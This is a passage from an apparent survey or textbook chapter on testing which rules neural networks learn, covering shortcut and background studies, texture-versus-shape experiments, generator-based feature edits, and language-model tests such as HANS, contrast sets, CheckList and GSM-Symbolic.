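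Testers can also blind the model that checks a hypothesis, so that it doesn't know which answer would support the hypothesis. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, one model reads responses from two language models and proposes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second model sees the hypothesis and new responses, without knowing which model wrote each one, and scores how well each response fits one side or the other. The hypothesis fails if the scores don't separate the two models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) has AI models sort transcripts into fixed categories and reports their agreement with a human reader for each category, so readers can see which categories the models judge badly even when the average is high.

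### Expected patterns and invisible features

One objection to manual inspection is that people find the patterns they expect, and the students' guesses support it. When three students saw the same group of errors from Domino or PlaneSpot, they all gave the same explanation only 25% of the time and gave three different ones 30% of the time. At least some of those explanations must have come from the students' own expectations.

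The fourth step exposes a wrong guess only if the tester chooses inputs on which the guess could fail. A hundred more images of castles under cloud would fit both the rule "cloudy means castle" and the shape rule, so they could not show which is right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show users examples that contradict their guess, since most existing tools look for examples that support it. Using an AI model as the tester does not remove the concern. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same bias in language models trying to discover a hidden rule. It compares how often they test cases that fit their current guess with how often they test cases that don't.

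Disagreement between people can also be useful. If they offer three explanations, a tester can compare three rules. The checks in the X-ray and horse cases did not depend on who had made the guess, and anyone could have repeated them. So the first objection is a good reason to distrust an untested explanation, but not to distrust one that has survived a well-chosen test.

The objection that people cannot notice a feature they cannot perceive is harder to answer. Borowski and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing Ilyas and colleagues' work on non-robust features. Heatmaps show where a network is sensitive, which helps when the feature is in an unexpected place, like the tag or the blue filling, but people still have to work out what the network is sensitive to. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) adds that heatmaps can fail basic checks or change under small perturbations.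 Researchers have also tested heatmaps on networks with known triggers. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that using heatmaps is laborious, since experts have to look through large sets of them.

A tester can sometimes confirm a shortcut without seeing the feature behind it. Zech and colleagues showed that their network used the hospital even though they could not list all the cues that identified it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive scans from the negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The method found both of these shortcuts in one public set of COVID-19 scans and neither in three sets that medical professionals had assembled. But someone had to think of each possible shortcut before testing for it. A gradient search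 is far more likely than a person looking at pictures to find a weakness that involves a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, because nobody would think to name such a pattern.

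## Larger semantic changes to images

A tester who suspects that a network relies on some visible feature can change that feature, leave the rest of the image alone, and see whether the answer changes. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two chest X-rays. Such a semantic perturbation is a controlled experiment, and it supports a conclusion about one feature only if nothing else that affects the network changed.

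In the castle example, the sky has the same weight in every photograph, but in a real network the effect of a change usually depends on the rest of the picture. The tester therefore has to repeat the change on many photographs.

Editing can also introduce unintended changes. If the tester replaces the cloudy sky behind a castle with a clear one, the network may respond to the seam around the towers. Pasting in a different cloudy sky is a good control, because it leaves the same seam without changing the weather. If the answer changes then too, the tester can't attribute the first change to the weather.

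### Backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested how backgrounds affect image classifiers. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one set of images, the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and in a second set it came from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. Both sets have the same editing flaws, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them estimates the effect of the background's class.

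A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the unedited photographs correctly, 82.3% of the images given a new background from the same class, and 76.3% of the images given a random background. Accuracy fell by about 20 points with random backgrounds, but it also fell by about 14 with the same-class backgrounds used as a control, so only the difference of about 6 points can be attributed to misleading backgrounds. That difference ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet networks in the study. It was 14 points for a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs from the nine classes, so reliance on backgrounds depends on the training data as well as the network's design.

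Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, like the error rate under PGD.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the mismatch between object and background on a scale instead of using two categories. The last layer of an image classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. They averaged these similarities over ten classifiers to rank how far every class is from every other, then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds at all distances in this ranking. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, and it was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the furthest pairings than for the closest. The trend remained after they corrected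 for the object's size and position, but the curve looked quite different when they ranked the classes by the meanings of their names.

The averages also hide an opposite effect on a minority of backgrounds, where accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. These backgrounds were more often scenes connected with people than natural scenes. A wrong answer also did not always mean that the network had missed the object. Bersch and colleagues looked inside a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information from them, and found that in some of its errors many patches still indicated the correct class.

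### Poses

Turning an object in a photograph is difficult, but a 3D renderer can show an object from any angle and keep everything else the same. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) used a renderer to search for poses that fool image classifiers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the search uses the network's weights, as PGD does, but doesn't limit how far the new pose can be from the original.

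Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, mapped how a network's confidence varies with the viewing angle. When they moved the viewpoint slightly around a drawn teapot, the classifier InceptionV3's confidence in "teapot" dropped from 100% to almost 0%. People in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every side. The difference between drawings and photographs cannot explain the drop, because the network's confidence was 100% for the same drawn teapot from a slightly different angle.

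When Hamdi and Ghanem also varied the height of the viewpoint, they found small regions of failure surrounded by angles at which InceptionV3 was very confident. A tester who tried only a few angles could easily miss these regions. Trying every angle soon takes too much computation, since 100 settings for each of two angles make 10,000 pictures, and two more variables, such as lighting and distance, would make 100 million. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start from one pose and expand a region around it for as long as the network stays confident inside. By this measure, InceptionV3 was less robust than ResNet-50, although it is more accurate on ImageNet.

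### Texture against shape

The best-known semantic test of image classifiers sets shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which of the two convolutional neural networks (CNNs) use to recognise objects. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but almost no texture, and the networks did much worse on them than people did. However, a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because it has never seen one.

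Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that look more like photographs but have conflicting shapes and textures. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another and can produce, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. Participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer, then saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category.

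The measure includes only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape in 95.9% of these cases, ResNet-50's in 22.1%, and the other three networks' in 17.2% to 42.9%.

The preference for texture came from the training images rather than the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. They also tested a network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of the painted versions. Small patches are thus enough to do fairly well on ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn texture because it is enough for the task.

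*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this experiment. First, the texture pictures also contained colour and small shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a picture of many copies of the object side by side, so a "bottle texture" contained whole bottles. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the picture than the shape did. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

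Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time instead. They altered 800 photographs in the same 16 categories by cutting them into squares and shuffling the squares, by smoothing away fine surface detail with a filter that keeps edges, or by removing the colour. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid of squares breaks up an object's overall shape, and shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of its parts. Twenty people saw the same pictures and chose a written name for each. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

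| | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. In the same tests, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

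The two percentages compare texture and local shape less directly than they appear to, because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's own measures, in a check with nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Removing more of the shape than of the texture will tend to make shape look more important. Shuffling also creates hard edges between the squares, which could confuse a network by themselves. However, the same smoothing filter caused large losses in the networks for aerial and satellite images, so it does remove texture that a network can use.

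### How two designs can give different rules

The sky network shows how the results of both experiments could hold for the same network. Its score on an unaltered photograph is s + 2c, where s stands for the building and c for the sky. In a conflict test, the tester shows it castles under clear skies and palaces under cloud, and it classifies by the sky every time. In a suppression test, the tester paints every sky a neutral grey, which makes c zero and leaves a score of s. The network then classifies every photograph correctly, slightly better than its usual 99%. If the tester instead hides the building, the score is 2c and the network is still right 99% of the time.

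The conflict test suggests that the network judges by the sky, while the suppression test suggests that it needs neither feature. Both accurately describe the results, and the rule s + 2c predicts both. A conflict test measures which feature determines the network's answer when two features point to different answers, and a suppression test measures how well the network performs with the remaining features. A tester can't predict the result of one test from the other alone.

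The work of Burgert and colleagues is therefore good evidence against the claim that networks need fine texture to recognise ordinary photographs, but it does not show that networks would favour shape over texture when the two conflict. The two studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues contrast it with an object's overall shape and let it include small repeated shapes, which Burgert and colleagues count as local shape. The studies largely agree on the question they both address, since the basic ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy when pictures kept their local detail but lost their overall shape than when they lost both.

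Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both designs in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, partly because a ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either feature. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape preference as one that identifies 80% and 20%. This matters for the conflict images because few of them are clear. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose among all their classes, the networks' first answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither.

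Their own test shows each feature by itself, using 6,000 images, half from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and half from ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. An image scores 1 if the network ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. The texture preference is the average score on the texture images divided by the sum of the average scores on the texture and shape images. For a standard ResNet-50 this was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the images of Geirhos and colleagues.

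The new figure also depends on the test, because the shape and texture scores come from different classes. Harder clock images or easier strawberry images would change the ratio. The figure also measures how well a network recognises one feature alone, which is a third question. A claim that a network is "biased towards texture" is therefore incomplete without the images and the measure used. For example, Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training appeared to increase the preference for shape on the conflict images, more than training methods designed for that purpose did. On their own images, it did not significantly change the preference, and it did not make networks better at recognising either feature.

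### Changes made inside a generative model

In all of these tests, someone chose the feature in advance. A generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, can be used to search for features automatically. Changing some of the numbers may change the colour of a dog or the shape of a hill. Because the image depends smoothly on the numbers, a tester can use the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the numbers to find which changes would affect the answer most. Edits made this way cover many more features than hand-made edits and usually blend better into the picture, but they are harder to interpret because someone has to work out afterwards what each one changed.

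In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele trained a model that separates an object's appearance from its pose. They kept the pose and the rest of the scene fixed and searched for an appearance that would fool YOLOv3, a program that finds and names objects in photographs. An unrestricted search often produced unrealistic images, so they allowed only mixtures of the appearances of real objects from the same class. One bird gradually acquired a brown head and a yellow circle on its body, and YOLOv3 detected a dog and a frisbee. Changing the appearance of a single object in each picture lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100, by more than 20 points. These failures show that appearance matters, but the search can change many parts of the object at once, so we can't tell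 from them which change was responsible.

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu et al., 2020) uses a generative model, BigGAN, to test whether training against pixel perturbations also protects a network against semantic ones. BigGAN builds an image in a series of layers. The early layers determine coarse features, such as the shape of a building, and the late ones determine fine features, such as the texture of a brick. Dunn and colleagues altered the activations in chosen layers, starting with tiny changes and allowing larger ones until the classifier gave a wrong label they had picked at random. Five people voted on whether each picture still showed its original class.

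The table gives the average size of the change that produced the wrong label. A larger number means a more robust classifier. The sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | Early layers (coarse) | Middle layers | Late layers (fine) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (PGD) | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
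| ResNet-50, adversarial training (one-step) | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 much harder to fool with fine changes, but the coarse changes needed to fool it were only about a third as large as they were without that training. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore fine detail has to depend more on coarse features, and can depend on unreliable ones such as background colour. This fits the finding of Tramèr and colleagues that robust networks can miss changes that alter the correct answer.

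Part of the difference may be due to the adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy. The two networks were right on 57.9% and 55.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Dunn and colleagues started with pictures that each classifier got right, but a less accurate network may get them right by a smaller margin. On handwritten digits, adversarial training neither helped nor harmed robustness to coarse changes. The safest conclusion is that resistance to small pixel changes does not carry over to coarse semantic ones, and that on photographs it can come with greater vulnerability to them.

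### Finding and naming features with Detect

Neither of these searches shows which feature caused a failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes Detect, a tool that changes one feature at a time and then uses an AI model to identify what changed. Detect depends on three definitions.

- A feature is relevant to the task if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and have different correct labels.
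- It is irrelevant if no such pair exists, so that changing the feature never changes the correct label.
- It is spurious if it is irrelevant but there is a pair of inputs, differing only in that feature, for which the network's score for the class differs by more than a threshold τ.

In their search for spurious features, Chen and colleagues set the threshold τ to 40% of the original score. In the castle example, the building is relevant and the sky is irrelevant. The original image of a castle under cloud scores 3, so τ is 1.2. Clearing the sky changes the score by 4, so the sky is a spurious feature. The number of windows is also irrelevant, but changing it leaves the score at 3, so it isn't spurious. One pair of images is enough to meet the definition, so a spurious feature may rarely or never cause errors.

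Detect makes its images with StyleGAN, a generator controlled by 9,088 numbers called channels. Many channels each affect one recognisable feature, such as the lighting or the height of the eyebrows.

1. It generates a face and records the classifier's score for "glasses".
2. It uses the gradient to estimate how strongly each channel affects the score, and keeps the most sensitive channels, up to 15 in each early or middle layer of the generator and 5 in each of the finest layers.
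3. It moves each of these channels by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence, and keeps those that lower it by more than the threshold.
4. It shows a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, the original face, the altered face and a map of the difference. The model judges whether the glasses changed. Detect repeats this over several faces and takes a majority vote.
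5. If the glasses did not change, Detect records the channel as spurious. If they did, it adjusts the size of the change until the face lies close to the point at which the classifier's answer flips, and the vision-language model labels the new image.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of estimating sensitivity in the second step. Using the gradient took about 5.5 seconds, and averaging it over several slightly noisy copies took 5.8. The changes found with these two methods lowered the score by 0.51 and 0.58 on average, a negligible difference given how much the results varied. Testing every channel separately took 140 seconds and lowered the score by only 0.06, but it works even when the classifier's gradient is not available.

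They then compared Detect with Mimicry, an earlier tool that blends all the features of two generated images. For a fair comparison, they used a simplified version of Detect that doesn't sort features into relevant and irrelevant. The last two columns show how far the generated images were from the point where the classifier's answer changes.

| Task | Time, Detect | Time, Mimicry | Distance, Detect | Distance, Mimicry |
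|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 s | 96.8 s | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 s | 96.3 s | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 s | 51.0 s | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 s | 12.3 s | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Detect was faster than Mimicry on every task and changed the pictures less. It came closer to the boundary on both face tasks, but Mimicry came closer on cars, and there was no clear difference on dogs. The full version of Detect did worse than Mimicry on gender, at 2.44, probably because gender involves changes to the whole face and Detect alters one feature at a time.

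Chen and colleagues also compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer whose main layers they had left unchanged from earlier training. Both classifiers were more than 99% accurate at recognising glasses. Of the channels that strongly affected the ResNet-50, 65% were relevant to the task, compared with 41% for the transformer, a difference that accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have revealed. The ResNet-50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer's included face width and lighting.

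Those percentages are only approximate, because the channels do not separate features perfectly. StyleGAN's channels score 0.75 on a measure where 1 means complete separation, and the alternative that Mimicry uses scores 0.54. A change to the glasses may therefore also alter the eyebrows a little. When this happens, Detect treats the channel as relevant and ignores the side effect, so it can miss a shortcut if the classifier was responding to the eyebrows. The published counts show the same problem. For the transformer, Chen and colleagues list 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels but only 60 different channels, so many must have counted as both, which the definitions do not allow.

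Chen and colleagues also report that Detect found spurious features that SpRAy, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used to group heatmaps, did not reveal. Chen's group had to rebuild SpRAy from its published description, and they judged its output by eye. Most of its heatmaps highlighted the area around the glasses, so a viewer could not tell whether the classifier was using the glasses or something next to them. This one visual comparison does not measure how often each method would find a known shortcut.

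Tools of this kind can test only the features that their generator varies, and Dunn and colleagues point out that generators often fail to learn some of the variation in their training data. Large edits can also change the correct label, so both groups needed people or an AI model to check the labels.

### Controlled experiments and benchmark scores

Psychologists have made two critiques of how researchers compare networks with people, and both are relevant to all of these tests. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to ranking networks as models of human vision by how well they predict people's responses to a large set of images. Features tend to occur together in such images, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of someone who relies on shape. On a benchmark of ordinary castle and palace photographs,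 for example, the sky network would score as an almost perfect model of a person who judges by shape. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue for experiments that vary one feature at a time.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, warns that test conditions affect how people and machines perform, even in controlled experiments, so different answers need not reflect different abilities. A fair comparison puts similar constraints on both. The objection to the outline icons in the texture experiment is an example, since the icons could have influenced the people but not the networks.

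Several researchers replied to Bowers and colleagues in the journal that published their article. Golan and colleagues answered that a good model of vision should explain both natural images and laboratory experiments, and that neural networks can do so because they make predictions for any image. They saw the failure of one network as a reason to build a better one. DiCarlo and colleagues objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and argued that shared benchmarks can include new comparisons between networks and people.

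These replies defend neural networks as models of human vision and benchmarks as a way of comparing them, but features that occur together are still a problem. Adding controlled experiments to a benchmark helps only if researchers report the results separately, because a single average would again hide which feature a network uses. One controlled experiment is also seldom enough. In the texture dispute, researchers needed several designs to tell which features a network prefers, which it needs, and which it can recognise alone.

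## Edited and optimised text for testing language models

A tester can change one feature of a text at a time, as with a photograph, but cannot make a change too small to see. A pixel's value can change by 1/255, whereas the smallest possible edit to a sentence changes a whole character. That one character may reverse the meaning, as when "the drug is now safe" becomes "the drug is not safe". Limiting the number of changed characters therefore does not reliably preserve a text's meaning, whereas the budget ε keeps an image looking the same. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, mention attempts to define a distance between texts, but found it more useful to rely on experts' judgement of which texts are similar.

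Readers may be able to see an edit, but testers usually require that it leave the correct answer unchanged. A typo leaves the sentence understandable, a paraphrase may replace every word but should keep the meaning, and an irrelevant addition should not affect the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies such edits at graded levels of severity, for example by adding more and more padding, and uses an edited question only if it passes checks that its meaning is unchanged.

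### Strings found by search

Testers can also use a computer to search for a text string that makes a model produce a chosen output. The string may be gibberish to a person. Finding one proves that the model can produce that output, which matters if the output is dangerous and someone might search for such a string on purpose.

Finding a string that produces a given output through optimisation is poor evidence about how often the output occurs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. If only one string in 10⁵⁰ produced the output, there would still be 10⁴⁴ such strings, but random sampling would almost certainly never find one. With so many strings to choose from, a search can find exceptions to almost any description of a model's behaviour.

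Finding an edit that changes a model's answer doesn't show which rule the model followed. Suppose adding a string to an arithmetic question changes the model's answer from right to wrong. The tester should also try random strings of the same length, because if they change the answer just as often, the model is sensitive to irrelevant text in general. The tester can also try the original string on separately trained models, much as Crawford and colleagues did with image perturbations, to see whether it exploits a pattern the models share or a quirk of one model.

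### Testing for a word-overlap shortcut

A tester who suspects that a model uses a particular shortcut can write sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right just by checking that every word of the conclusion appears in the premise. But it would also wrongly decide that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

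Training on the standard dataset did little to discourage this shortcut, because 2,158 of its examples fitted the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could classify them correctly using another shortcut, based on words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS for three versions of the shortcut. A model might accept any second sentence made up of words from the first, only one that is an unbroken run of words from the first, or only one that is a complete grammatical unit of the first, such as a clause. For each version, they wrote five templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. The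 models were nearly always right when the shortcut was right, but when it was wrong they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would score 50%. An overall average would have hidden this, because a model that always used the shortcut would score 50%, the same as one that guessed.

The sentences were somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty does not explain why almost all of the models' errors were in one of these two cases.

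"Uses word overlap" is still an incomplete description of BERT's rule. BERT failed whenever the subject and object had been swapped, but it was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, and most of the models did very well on the test. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, they left some templates out of the extra training. BERT handled some of the missing templates well. However, when the second sentence never followed from the passive sentences in the extra training, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences from which it did follow. BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another, the assumption that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

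### Contrast sets and consistency on pairs

HANS tests shortcuts that researchers already suspected. Gardner and colleagues proposed a broader method, in which the people who built a dataset make small edits to its test examples that usually change the correct answer. An original and its edits form a contrast set. The editors don't look at any model's answers, so that the edits do not reflect one model's quirks. Making these edits is nearly the opposite of an adversarial search, which looks for changes that alter the model's answer but not the correct one.

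They scored models by consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. Consistency cannot be calculated from accuracy on the originals and accuracy on the edited versions alone. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 originals and on 80 of their 100 edited versions. It could be right on both in as many as 80 pairs, or in as few as 70 if the 10 wrong originals and 20 wrong edits all fall in different pairs. If its successes on originals and edits were unrelated, the expected number would be 72.

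A tester should also report results by pair, because the same fall in accuracy can be stronger or weaker evidence that the edits made the questions harder for the model. With the same figures, accuracy falls by ten points whether there are 80 consistent pairs or 70. With 80, the model lost ten right answers after the edit and gained none. With 70, it lost 20 and gained ten. If the edits made no difference on average, each pair with exactly one right answer would be as likely to favour the edit as the original. A split at least as uneven as ten to none would then occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 20 to ten about 10% of the time.

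Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. For four of these datasets, they also tested people who had not written the edits. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Model, originals | Model, edits | Model, consistency | People, originals | People, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (does a statement support a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
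| Quoref (whom or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People did almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals, so the model's drop of nearly ten points was probably not because the edited reviews were harder. On Quoref, people's scores fell by about seven points, so added difficulty may explain part of the model's 15-point drop.

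The film reviews also show how consistency can help identify a rule. Each edit turns a positive review into a negative one or the reverse. The model was wrong on 6.2% of originals and 15.8% of edits, which add up to 22.0%, and it failed to be consistent on 22.2% of pairs. Nearly every failed pair must therefore have contained exactly one error, so the model gave both reviews the same label, which is an invariance failure.

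A program that analyses grammar failed in the same way. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words after "with" describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" they describe the demanding. The program got both sentences right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it usually relied on the words before "with" and ignored those after it. They also note that contrast sets can show that a model's rule is wrong but can't prove it right, because no set contains every possible edit.

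### Lists of abilities to test

Testers often overlook whole kinds of failure. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which gives testers a list of abilities to consider, such as handling negation, names and the order of events. For each ability, it suggests three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple new examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor".
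- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typo.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its tone more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried such tests in 2019 on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring characters changed 6% to 10% of the services' answers, and adding a random web address or user name changed 10% to 25%. All three services misjudged at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

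A model may fail many tests for reasons other than the skill being tested. Two research models failed more than 95% of tests in which a neutral statement should stay neutral after a negation, such as "This aircraft is not private". Their training data had only positive and negative labels, so they may have failed because they had no neutral label rather than because they mishandled negation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a user study with 18 people who had experience with language software. Each had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. Participants could write only minimum functionality tests. A third had no guidance, a third had the list of abilities, and a third had the list and a tool for generating examples from templates.

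| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Faults worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in faults found came from the list. The participants rated the severity of their own findings, but another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals. In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's service found many previously unknown faults in a product it had already tested extensively. Neither study checked whether testers could then predict the model's answers on new inputs, so the studies show that CheckList helps people find failures, but not that it helps them identify the rule the model learned.

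### Mathematics problems with new numbers

If a model has seen a test problem during training, it may answer from memory. Changing the numbers should expose this, because the remembered answer is then wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, went from 95.0% to 94.9%. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

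Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) gave a simpler possible reason in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*: the new numbers were larger. One problem originally involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the small model Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

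Ivanova and colleagues also found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different statistical test, and they accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. One of the three drops also looks doubtful, because the published results list exactly the same average and spread on the new versions for Gemma-7b and its variant Gemma-7b-it, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. This suggests a copying error.

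Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Eight models, not including Gemma-7b, showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. The change in those four may still be real, but it is no longer good evidence of memorisation.

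### Irrelevant additions

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding remarks that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small model, from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was statistically significant for every model.

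Ambiguity might explain the error about the small kiwis. People seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a reader could suppose that the small kiwis do not count. But ambiguity does not explain every error. Another problem gave current prices, asked how much Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices.

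*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the original additions were not public, Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Scores first fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the additions as truly irrelevant. On those, the three models' scores fell by at most two percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The result was the same when Opus 4.6 classified the additions, although it accepted 36% of them instead of 12%.

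The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the post used the version that was current when the original study came out. That version's drop disappeared too, so progress since 2024 cannot be the explanation. Either the models had been responding to real ambiguity, or the filter had removed the most misleading additions. The second possibility is hard to rule out because AI models did the filtering. If language models tend to treat irrelevant remarks as relevant, a model acting as judge will discard the additions that would expose this fault. Human judges would provide a better check. With only 117 problems, the test could also miss a drop of a few points.

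### Problems that need a new method

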